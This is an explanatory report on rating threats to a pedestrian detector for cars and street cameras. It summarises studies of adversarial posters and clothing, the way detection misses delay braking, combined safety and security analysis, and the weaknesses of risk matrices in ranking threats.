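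Analysts without field evidence can rate threats much more confidently. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* uses DREAD, which averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The paper gives vehicle cameras an average of 4.8, with the top score of 5 for both reproducibility and exploitability. The tests on production cars suggest reproducibility depends heavily on the attack and the car. The average also combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does, so readers cannot use 4.8 as a likelihood.

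### How often attacks happen

For ordinary software, teams have a rough base rate for exploitation. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

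This matters for VLPD because its training servers, programming libraries and model registry all run ordinary software. Suppose these contain 50 recorded flaws, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of being one that attackers exploit somewhere. The probability that attackers exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. The chance that someone breaks into this team's servers is a separate figure, since the attackers may target other organisations. The team can improve the estimate by checking which of its flaws attackers are already using and whether an outsider can reach them.

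There is no comparable count of machine-learning attacks, and surveys fill only part of the gap. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems and found no characteristic of the organisations that predicted exposure to attacks, so a team has little basis for assuming that its firm is an unlikely target. Practitioners can also report only the attacks they noticed, and a backdoor has no visible effect while it is dormant.

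Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They found that researchers often assume the attacker has information that usually isn't available in practice. A team that takes its points for "knowledge of the target" from a research paper may therefore overestimate how easy it is to attack a private detector. The assumption is fair for VLPD because its code is public.

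There is too little data to estimate a precise probability for a poster or a backdoor. The team can define each likelihood level as a range, such as 1% to 10% over the next year for "medium", and note whether each rating comes from field tests, incidents or judgement alone.

### When to rate a threat again

Breier and Hou point out that analysts rate elapsed time against what experts know on the day of the rating. Every rating therefore needs a date, and some events should make the team revisit it before the next scheduled review. ISO/SAE 21434 does not explicitly specify how to update the results, so the team has to choose these events itself. The table applies some of them to VLPD, using the totals calculated above.

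| Event | What to reconsider | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a finished poster file that works on VLPD | Elapsed time and expertise | The total falls from 11 to 1. Feasibility was already high, but likelihood rises because more people can try |
| The weights of a confidential detector leak | Knowledge of the target | The poster goes from 18 to 11, or from medium to high |
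| An attacker steals a password that lets them replace the supplier's files | Elapsed time, expertise and window | The break-in might fall from 38 to 17, or from very low to medium |
| The team accepts only files with a verified fingerprint | Whether the similar-name attack still works | The break-in may become the easiest remaining path |
| The developers add lidar or start retraining on live images | The diagram and the list of threats | New threats need their own ratings |
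| The company moves from a small trial to public roads | Exposure and motive | Feasibility stays the same, but likelihood may rise |
| Engineers find an adversarial poster near a test route | The estimated rate of attempts | Likelihood rises even if the poster failed |

A year without a detected attack is weak evidence that attacks are unlikely. If attackers made one attempt every five years on average, a team would see no attempts in a given year about 82% of the time, even if it detected every one. The team should lower the likelihood rating only if it has watched for long enough, with monitoring that would have caught the attack.

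## Rating system impact and operational consequence

A team rates system impact, the effect on the detector, separately from operational consequence, the effect on whoever relies on it, because the same detection error can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. When VLPD misses a pedestrian, its output lacks one box, wherever the pedestrian is standing. The car would have driven past a pedestrian behind a crash barrier anyway, but it may hit one on a crossing.

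The consequence of a false detection also depends on how the car uses it and on the surrounding traffic. In road tests reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a poster made a production car display a speed limit of 5 km/h. A driver would probably ignore this, but a car that automatically followed the limit might brake hard in front of fast traffic.

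Separate ratings also save work when the use changes. If a company built VLPD for cars and later sold it for street cameras, it could keep much of its evidence about the detector's errors and focus on reassessing the consequences.

### The severity scale in the VLPD case

Zhang and colleagues use a three-level severity scale, shown by the colour of each cell in their threat matrix.

| Level | Definition | What it measures |
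|---|---|---|
| Low (green) | Minor disruption that leaves core functions intact and causes no significant damage | Both |
| Medium (yellow) | Disruption that affects performance or data integrity, without direct physical harm or significant financial loss | Mainly the system, with a limit on outside harm |
| High (red) | A situation that could lead to injury, substantial financial loss, or significant damage to infrastructure or reputation | Mainly outside harm |

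The scale mixes system impact with operational consequence. A threat that made VLPD miss half of all pedestrians would be rated medium in a laboratory and high on a road. The scale also defines medium disruptions by actual outcomes (they "do not cause" physical harm) and high ones by possible outcomes (they "could lead to" it). Almost any missed pedestrian could lead to an injury, so a cautious analyst might rate nearly every threat to accuracy as high, while one who considered the usual outcome might rate the same threats as medium.

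The solution architect and the MLOps engineer made separate assessments, but each cell has only one colour, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the assessments. The MLOps engineer estimated the consequences but may not know whether a car can stop in time, so the team would need someone who understands the car's planning and braking.

The scale does not mention privacy either. Zhang and colleagues consider the exposure of images from EE-1 and EE-2 a low risk with minimal impact on system functionality, although they acknowledge it could affect pedestrians' privacy. Copying a photograph doesn't stop a detector from working, so a rating based on functionality will be low even if the photograph shows someone entering a clinic.

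A team can avoid these problems by rating system impact and operational consequence on separate scales. The system impact scale can use measurable terms, such as the share of pedestrians the detector misses and for how long. The operational consequence scale can then rate the harm that results in a specified use.

### From a missed pedestrian to late braking

A detector error changes what a car does only if it persists through the later stages of processing. The detector's output passes through tracking and sensor fusion, which combines the camera's results with those from other sensors, such as lidar. Prediction software then estimates where people will move, planning software chooses a path and speed, and control software applies the brakes.

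A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. At 20 frames a second, it moves 0.7 metres between frames. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road 25 metres ahead when they first become visible, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². Its braking distance is:

v² ÷ 2a = 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 16.1 metres

| Delay in detection | Distance travelled before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Stops 8.9 m short of the pedestrian |
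| 1 frame (0.05 s) | 0.7 m | Stops 8.2 m short |
| 12 frames (0.6 s) | 8.3 m | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 20 frames (1 s) | 13.9 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h |

These figures exclude computing time and brake response time. A single missed frame makes little difference here, but a full second of missed frames causes a collision. The team therefore needs to know how long errors persist as well as how often they occur.

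*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises standard detection scores for treating all errors equally. It proposes rating each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision, including how sharply it must swerve. The same idea applies to braking. In the example, a one-second delay raises the deceleration needed to stop in time from 3.9 to 8.7 m/s², which is more than the car's brakes can provide. A team can use such measures before it has a complete driving system, but they don't show how the car's planner would respond to the error.

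#### Tracking and repeated misses

Tracking can bridge short gaps in detection. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes trackers that start a track after a set number of consecutive detections and end it after a set number of consecutive misses. The driving software Autoware uses 3 and 5, while a tracker from a research paper uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second and 50 km/h, the Autoware tracker would drop an undetected pedestrian after 0.25 seconds, or 3.5 metres of travel, and the research tracker after two seconds, or 27.8 metres. Neither can help if the attack hides the pedestrian from the start, because no track is created.

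*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 50% chance of a miss, the probability of missing all 14 would be 0.5^14, or about 1 in 16,000. With a 90% chance per frame, it would be about 23%.

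Misses are unlikely to be independent during an attack, because consecutive frames look alike and contain the same poster. Long runs of misses may therefore be much more common than this calculation suggests. A miss rate measured on separate photographs does not measure how often such runs occur, so the team also needs to test on video.

#### Sensor fusion and planning

The 2025 *SoK* on sensor attacks draws on 121 papers to map how errors spread through cars, ground robots and drones. Its graphs show each error as a node and give the conditions for one error to cause the next. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, meaning that it affects several frames but not reliably. Medium continuity can be enough to mislead a tracker, which may turn the intermittent error into a lasting one. Prediction errors require high continuity, meaning that an error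 is reliably present in every frame.

A patch that hides an object from a camera can cause a collision only if it works with high continuity, the object is close to a moving vehicle, and the vehicle relies on the camera alone. If the vehicle also has lidar, the outcome depends on how it combines the sensors. If it brakes when either sensor detects a person, an attacker must fool both to hide someone but only one to trigger unnecessary braking. If it brakes only when both sensors detect a person, an attacker can hide someone by fooling one sensor but must fool both to trigger unnecessary braking.

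Distance can also change the outcome. According to the *SoK*, attackers have difficulty creating a false lidar object within five metres of a modern sensor, which limits their ability to trigger hard braking directly. They may have more success with a moving false vehicle farther away. If the car tracks it and predicts that it will cut in, the planner may brake before the false vehicle gets close.

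Two experts built each graph separately and then resolved their differences. The graphs can help a team find paths to harm, but they don't give the probability of each path. They also cover only cars with separate perception and planning software, not cars in which one neural network does the whole job.

### Studies that measured the vehicle's behaviour

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that fool a detector also make a car break traffic rules or crash. They filmed stop signs with published attack patterns at distances from 45 to 4 metres and measured how often detectors recognised them. Then they simulated a car with a tracker, planner and controller, and randomly removed stop sign detections to match the measured rates.

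The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71% against its detector. Even so, the car ran no stop signs in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph. The attacks worked mainly at long range, and the car recognised the sign once it got closer. It needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and one detector still recognised the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15–20 metres.

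Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which detection affects braking. This raised the share of runs in which the car ran the sign by about 70 percentage points on average. The car's settings also affected the results. With Autoware's tracker settings, one of the original attacks succeeded in 50% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none at 6 m/s².

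The tests also included an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer and a redesigned version of it. The table shows each pattern's collision rate, averaged across three detectors with ten runs per detector at each speed.

| Speed | Collisions with the original pattern | Collisions with the redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 80% | 97% |

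The original pattern and the detectors were the same at every speed, so the rise from 7% to 80% came from how much time and distance the car had. A team that rated only the detectors' errors would miss this difference.

These collisions also contradict the paper's conclusion that representative earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system. That conclusion holds only for the stop sign attacks under the main test settings. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate without an attack for the pedestrian tests, so some collisions may have had other causes. They also remove detections at random, although misses tend to cluster, and this could make an attack look less dangerous than it is. On the other hand, their attacker had full access to the detector, which a real attacker may lack.

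#### Production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested attacks on production cars and found a low overall success rate, because two combinations of car, sign and attack worked and 28 had no effect. An attack may work every time on one car model and never on another, so a team should not assume the same small chance of success against every car.

A car's memory of earlier detections guards less well against missing a pedestrian than against missing a sign. The cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, but ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. A pedestrian may also move while hidden. The researchers measured what the cars displayed, so their results don't show how a car would have driven.

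#### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make a simulated car stop for a sign that wasn't there. They hid an attack pattern in a picture of a red flower and printed it on pedestrians' T-shirts, either whole on one shirt or split between two. The pedestrians stood still or walked alongside the car to stay in view. The table gives the results for walking pedestrians.

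| Set-up | Full stops in ten runs |
|---|---|
| One pedestrian with the whole pattern | 0 |
| Two pedestrians with half the pattern each | 5 |
| Two pedestrians with half the plain flower picture each | 3 |
| Two pedestrians with no picture | 1 |

The car never stopped fully for a false sign when the pedestrians stood still. With one walking pedestrian, it reported stop signs more than twice as often as pedestrians but still drove on. This supports the view that an error has to persist to change the car's behaviour.

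The evidence for the attack pattern is weaker. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.03 when comparing two walking pedestrians with one. It gives about 0.65 when comparing the attack pattern with the plain flower, so the difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues considered 27 driving programs and chose the only one that stopped properly at stop signs. A false stop sign that makes this program stop might have had little effect on the others. The people most at risk from an unnecessary stop may be those in the car behind.

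Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, inserted errors directly into the output of a simulated lidar detector. On a highway, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the braking controller treated it as new and restarted its estimate of the danger.

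Falsely detected obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of simulated highway runs, and most of these obstacles lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%, but such a rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At 20 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres while waiting for two extra frames.

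The figures from Ganiuly and colleagues should be treated with caution because the paper doesn't name the simulator and its results for runs without an attack are inconsistent. Ganiuly and colleagues say emergency braking started when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away. It occurred in 6.1% of those runs, yet the shortest time to collision they report is 1.6 seconds. Their account of how errors delay braking is plausible, but a team shouldn't use their collision rates as estimates for a real car.

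*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) shows why the size of an attack is a poor measure of its consequence. It simulated false messages between vehicles, not attacks on cameras. Flooding the network produced the most messages (234,637), but there were 65 collisions, compared with 66 without an attack. There were 105 collisions when the messages contained false information about speed and motion. A test that combined the attacks had 66 collisions, the same total as without an attack, but seven of them were associated with an attack. A team should therefore trace which collisions involved false information as well as compare totals.

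### Combining hazard analysis with threat analysis

Car makers already judge the consequences of dangerous malfunctions with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), set out in ISO 26262. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which covers attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two in a six-step workflow for neural-network perception. The table follows the paper's example of a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road.

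| Step | Hazard analysis | Threat analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the item | A perception module that takes camera images and sends its results to the planner | The same module |
| 2. Analyse functions and assets | The module should interpret the surroundings correctly | The perception outputs need integrity |
| 3. Identify hazards and threats | A crafted input causes a misclassification, which leads to unsafe behaviour | Someone puts the sticker on a vehicle, and the network fails to detect it |
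| 4–5. Assess and classify the risk | Rate severity, exposure and controllability | Impact is high because of a potential crash; feasibility is medium because the attacker has to get close; the resulting risk is high |
| 6. Decide what to do | Set the safety goal of keeping perception robust against manipulated inputs | Reduce the risk through physical robustness and adversarial training |

The hazard analysis rates severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation), and controllability (whether someone could still prevent the harm). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D (the strictest), which sets how rigorous the safety work must be. Pavlitska and colleagues give the adversarial hazard the worst controllability class, C3, because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on.

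The workflow lets security analysts use what safety engineers know about crashes. However, exposure means something different in an attack. A dark, wet crossing may be rare in ordinary driving, but an attacker can choose to wait there, so a low exposure rating should not automatically reduce the rating of a deliberate attack.

The published example also treats slow perception as less serious in its threat analysis than in its hazard analysis. In the hazard analysis, slow perception prevents the car from braking or steering in time, and no driver can intervene. In the threat analysis, an attacker who slows perception with rapid scene changes causes only a medium impact, described as "late response". At 50 km/h, a one-second delay could be fatal, so the analysts should have explained why they considered the attack less harmful than the failure.

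Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, without incident data or checks by several experts. The workflow helps a team organise its reasoning, but the paper doesn't show that the resulting ratings are more accurate than those from separate analyses.

### Four categories of impact

ISO/SAE 21434 divides harm to road users into four categories and rates each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. Keeping the ratings separate prevents a low rating in one category, such as privacy, from hiding a severe rating in another, such as safety.

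| Category | What it covers | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Physical injury | The car hits a person it failed to detect |
| Financial | Loss of money or property | The owner pays for repairs after needless hard braking |
| Operational | Loss of a vehicle function | The car switches off automated driving because it receives no images |
| Privacy | Harm from exposed personal data | A stranger copies footage that shows where someone lives |

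"Operational" is narrower here than in "operational consequence", which can include all four categories.

### One VLPD threat in a car and on a street camera

Zhang and colleagues name urban surveillance as a use for VLPD but discuss consequences almost entirely in terms of driving. The table below rates the same threat for a car and a street camera. Someone puts up a printed pattern that makes the detector miss a person standing next to the pattern in 90% of frames (a figure invented for this example). The car uses VLPD to decide when to brake and has no other way to detect pedestrians. The street camera uses it to alert a guard when someone enters a closed car park at night. The standard covers road vehicles, so applying its categories to the street camera is an adaptation.

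| Rating | Car | Street camera |
|---|---|---|
| System impact | High: the detector misses the person in 90% of frames | High: the detector misses the person in 90% of frames |
| Safety | Severe: the car may kill the person | Negligible: no vehicle or machine responds to the detector |
| Financial | Major: medical costs and lost income | Moderate: a thief may steal from parked cars |
| Operational | Major: automatic braking fails when needed | Moderate: the guard may receive a late alert or none |
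| Privacy | Negligible: the attack exposes no personal data | Negligible: the attack exposes no personal data |
| Level on Zhang and colleagues' scale | High | Medium, unless the theft causes substantial loss |

The consequence may be even smaller for the street camera because it has more time to detect someone. A person who spends 20 seconds in view appears in 400 frames at 20 frames a second. A 90% miss rate would still leave about 40 detections, and one might be enough to alert the guard. The car in the braking example has only 12 frames to spare. At the same miss rate, that would leave about one detection on average, which is too few for a tracker that needs three in a row.

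"Street surveillance" is too broad a description for a consequence rating. If the same camera controlled the barriers at a railway crossing, a person it failed to detect could die, and the safety rating would be severe. The team should record what decision depends on the detector's output, who or what makes that decision, and how much time there is to correct a mistake.

A different threat could reverse the ranking of the two uses. If someone copied the images, the system impact would be low for both because the detector would keep working. But a fixed street camera may record the same residents every day and reveal their routines, while a passing car may record each person only once. The team might therefore give the street camera the higher privacy rating.

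## Building and reading the threat matrix

The VLPD threat matrix has a row for each element of the diagram and a column for each STRIDE category. Each cell has a letter for likelihood (H for high, M for medium, L for low) and a background colour for severity. The table below gives the letters that Zhang and colleagues published, with identical rows combined.

| Elements | Number of elements | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
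|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE-1 (images) | 1 | H | H | L | L | M | L |
| EE-2 (pretrained models) | 1 | M | M | L | L | L | L |
| P-1 (feature extraction) and P-2 (pseudo labels) | 2 | L | M | L | M | M | M |
| P-3 (training) | 1 | L | M | M | M | M | M |
| P-4 (deployed detector) | 1 | L | M | M | M | H | M |
| DF-1 (incoming data) | 1 | H | H | L | L | H | L |
| DF-2 to DF-6 (other flows) | 5 | L | M | L | L | M | L |
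| DF-7 (last flow) | 1 | L | M | L | M | M | L |
| DS-1 to DS-3 (data stores) | 3 | L | M | M | M | L | L |

A cell is easier to read if you first put the threat into words. For example, denial of service at DF-1 means someone stops images from reaching feature extraction. The H means the SecMLOps engineer thought this likely, and the colour shows how much harm it would do.

One cell can cover several threats, as the cell for tampering at DF-1 does, but each cell has only one letter. Zhang and colleagues do not explain whether the letter describes the most likely of those threats or all of them together.

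### What the letters show

| Category | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Tampering | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Repudiation | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Information disclosure | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Denial of service | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Elevation of privilege | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 42 | 48 |

The six high cells describe only about three problems. Four of them, spoofing and tampering at EE-1 and at DF-1, concern false or altered data entering the pipeline. The other two are denial of service at DF-1 and at P-4. Counting high cells would give extra weight to bad incoming data, partly because the same attack would be counted four times.

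Two of those four cells, tampering at EE-1 and spoofing at DF-1, are not in the standard 58-cell chart. The chart covers the same attack under spoofing at EE-1 and tampering at DF-1.

The matrix also distinguishes between elements less than its size suggests, because its 16 published rows contain only nine different patterns of ratings. Elements with identical ratings may face similar threats, or the team may have rated them as groups. The paper doesn't describe DF-2 to DF-6 or the data stores individually, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

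Likelihood alone leaves many ties. The 96 cells form 4,560 pairs, and in 2,004 of them (44%) both cells have the same letter. The severity colours can break some of these ties, but only if the reader knows how to combine a letter with a colour.

### Where the matrix and the text disagree

Zhang and colleagues define "N" as low in the text but as "not applicable" in the caption, which uses "L" for low. No cell contains an N, so the letters in the matrix are clear. But the team never used "not applicable", even for combinations such as elevation of privilege at a data store. Some of the 48 low cells may therefore mean that the threat is unlikely, and others that it makes no sense for that element.

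The treatment of P-4 is a more serious problem. The text says the deployed detector faces "high risk from adversarial examples", but its tampering cell is medium and its spoofing cell is low. "Risk" may combine medium likelihood with severe harm, or the team may have counted these attacks under spoofing at EE-1, which is high. Neither explanation accounts for a later passage that lists adversarial examples at P-3 and P-4 among the high-risk threats to live use. P-3 trains the detector, and none of its cells is high.

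P-4 is rated high only for denial of service, and the paper gives no reason for this rating. Its discussion of denial of service covers only DF-1 and the first three processes. The discussion of repudiation describes all four processes as vulnerable and omits the data stores, but in the matrix P-1 and P-2 have low ratings and the data stores have medium ratings.

Because of these differences, a team working from the matrix would start at P-4 by protecting the detector from overload or interruption, while a team working from the text would start with adversarial examples.

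The matrix also loses one of the three assessments behind it, because a single colour has to represent both system impact and operational consequence. If the colour shows the worse of the two, a leaked model that still works normally but costs the company a lot of money looks the same as a detector that fails in a laboratory where nobody gets hurt.

### Turning ratings into priorities

Zhang and colleagues write that the threat matrix helps a team prioritise by considering likelihood and severity together, but they give no rule for combining the two. The usual tool for this is a risk matrix, which is different from a threat matrix. It has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell gives a priority, often green, yellow or red. A team would find each threat's priority in the cell that matches its two ratings.

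A three-by-three risk matrix lets a team rank some threats without arithmetic. Its nine cells form 36 pairs. In nine pairs, one cell is higher in both likelihood and severity, so a threat in that cell has the larger expected loss (its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause) if the ratings are right. In 18 pairs, the cells tie on one scale and differ on the other, so ranking the higher cell first is plausible but not certain to be correct. In the remaining nine, one threat is likelier and the other more severe, so the team needs a rule for ranking them.

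Many methods combine the ratings by turning them into numbers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, describes multiplying likelihood by severity, usually on scales from 1 to 5. *AssessITS* (2024), a method for organisations' computer systems, adds the threat and vulnerability levels, then multiplies the sum by the asset's value and the likelihood. It rates any result from 1 to 45 as low.

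A US Army matrix instead uses a weighted sum, adding 0.4 times the likelihood score to 0.6 times the consequence score. For example, an "almost certain" event (5) with "serious" consequences (3) scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes this as a product, but only a sum gives the published numbers.

#### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without specifying how far apart they are. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. Replacing the words with 1, 2 and 3 does not change this, because the numbers are still only labels.

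In the invented example below, low likelihood means less than 1% a year, medium means 1% to 10%, and high means more than 10%. A low loss is less than $10,000, a medium loss is $10,000 to $1 million, and a high loss is more than $1 million. The score is the likelihood rating multiplied by the loss rating.

| Threat | Probability in a year | Loss | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
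| A: someone blocks the training images | 50% | $8,000 | 3 and 1 | 3 | $4,000 |
| B: someone plants a backdoor in the encoder | 0.9% | $20 million | 1 and 3 | 3 | $180,000 |
| C: someone copies the model file | 2% | $20,000 | 2 and 2 | 4 | $400 |

C has the highest score and the smallest expected loss. A and B have the same score, although B's expected loss is 45 times larger.

The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. If the team numbered low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 5, A and B would score 5 and C would still score 4. C would fall from first place to last, even though the threats and the order of the levels stayed the same.

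*PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a report on checks in radiation treatment, acknowledges the same weakness in its own method, which multiplies three ratings. It adds that averaging scores from several raters is not justified either. If one analyst rated a threat 1 and another 3, the average would be "medium", which neither of them chose. The team would learn more by asking why the analysts disagreed.

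Expected loss is one reasonable way to rank threats, but Wall argues that risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. A car maker might tolerate many small repair bills but not one death, even if the expected cost in money were the same. Multiplying two ratings hides the fact that someone has to make this judgement.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research that rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and identified four problems with them:

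- They have poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.
- They can give a smaller risk the higher rating.
- Their categories are not enough to decide where to spend money. For example, a cheap fix for a yellow threat may prevent more harm than an expensive fix for a red one.
- Their inputs and outputs need subjective interpretation, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

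To illustrate the second problem, Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both could get the top frequency rating, but the small spills would count as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical. The matrix would rate the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

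#### The geometry behind the errors

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why no choice of colours can remove such errors. Suppose risk is probability multiplied by impact, with impact x on the horizontal axis and probability y on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. All the points with the same risk n lie on the curve:

y = n ÷ x

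The curve slopes downwards, but the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical and cannot follow it, so neighbouring cells always contain some points in the wrong order.

Cox therefore proposed three weaker rules. The first is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell, which means that red and green cells cannot share an edge. The second is that a slight rise in both probability and impact must not move a risk directly from green to red, so there has to be another colour in between. The third is that equal risks must have the same colour as far as possible at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies all three rules: green in the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow in the other three cells.

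This result is worrying in a pedestrian detector because every low-likelihood attack is green, including one that could kill someone. These attacks are green because the lowest likelihood level extends down to zero, and near zero even great harm gives a tiny expected loss.

A team also can't simply copy the pattern onto its own scales. In the example above, doing so would break the first rule, because the backdoor would be green with an expected loss of $180,000, while the red corner would start at just over $100,000 (10% of $1 million). The example has no upper limit on losses, whereas Cox's scales stop at 1.

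The team could instead set a minimum for its lowest likelihood level, say 0.1% a year. A low-likelihood threat with a high loss would then have an expected loss of more than $1,000, while a threat rated low on both scales would stay below $100. If only the low-low cell were green, the team could colour the low-likelihood, high-loss cell red without breaking the first rule.

Many published matrices fail basic standards of consistency. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined contained matrices with illogical colours, where some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

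#### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and a risk (frequency times severity) of 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. In this example, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one.

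Attacks on a detector may or may not follow this pattern. Small nuisances are easier to cause than fatal crashes, but attackers may put more effort into attacks that do more damage. A team can check its own ratings for the pattern by counting how many likely threats are mild and how many unlikely ones are severe.

### Replies from those who defend risk matrices

The usual defence of risk matrices is practical. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists among their advantages that they quickly show which issues matter most, so that people can focus on those. This supports using a matrix to sort threats roughly, but it does not answer Cox's objection to using the categories to allocate a budget.

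Defenders also argue that the numbers needed for a better method do not exist. Wall replies that experts who can rate a threat could instead help build a model of how the harm occurs. Krisper recommends estimating a range for each input and simulating many combinations. Even rough ranges can be enough to rank threats. Suppose the team estimates that the backdoor in the example has a probability of 0.1% to 3% and would cause a loss of $20 million. Its expected loss is then between $20,000 and $600,000. If blocked training images have a probability of 30% to 70% and cost $4,000 to $12,000, their expected loss is between $1,200 and $8,400. The ranges do not overlap, so the team can rank the backdoor higher. If they had overlapped, the team would know that its ranking was a guess.

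Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition under which Cox expected matrices to perform worst. Even so, the infections in the higher colour category had larger calculated risks than those in the lower one, but risks within the lowest category differed by a factor of 1,000. The reversals Cox predicted appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data.

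They concluded that people should keep using risk matrices "to inform, but not drive decision-making". The test is fairly weak support for the method because it covers only 12 hazards, few of them in the middle of the range, and the researchers assigned the severity ratings themselves.

#### Repairing the matrix

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) accept that conventional matrices have serious problems and try to fix these problems for weather warnings. They define every level with numbers, such as more than 100 mm of rain in a day, and never let the warning level fall as likelihood or severity rises. They also make the severity levels overlap, so "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme.

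They show why the overlap matters with two forecasts. The first gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather. The second gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If the matrix treats each level separately and starts warning at 10%, only the second forecast triggers a warning, even though the first gives a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. With overlapping levels, the first forecast also triggers a warning.

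A team analysing a detector could likewise estimate the probability that an attack causes at least a near miss, at least an injury, and at least one death. This would be clearer than assigning a single colour to anything that "could lead to" injury. Taggart and Wilke also score forecasts against what happened. Weather services can do this regularly, but a car maker may see too few attacks to check its ratings this way.

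The labels on the axes also matter. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, using invented flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix did not compare risks significantly better than people who read a short text. In the second, each level represented five times the value of the one below. People averaged 10.39 correct answers out of 18 when the labels ran 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, against 7.61 when they ran from 1 to 5. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer directly from the new labels.

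The experiments suggest that H, M and L are poor labels if "high" means a hundred times more likely than "low". They don't show whether better labels lead to better ratings, because the participants only read ratings and didn't make them. Sutherland and colleagues also note that most theoretical criticism concerns matrices with numerical scales, and that little research has examined matrices that rely on words.

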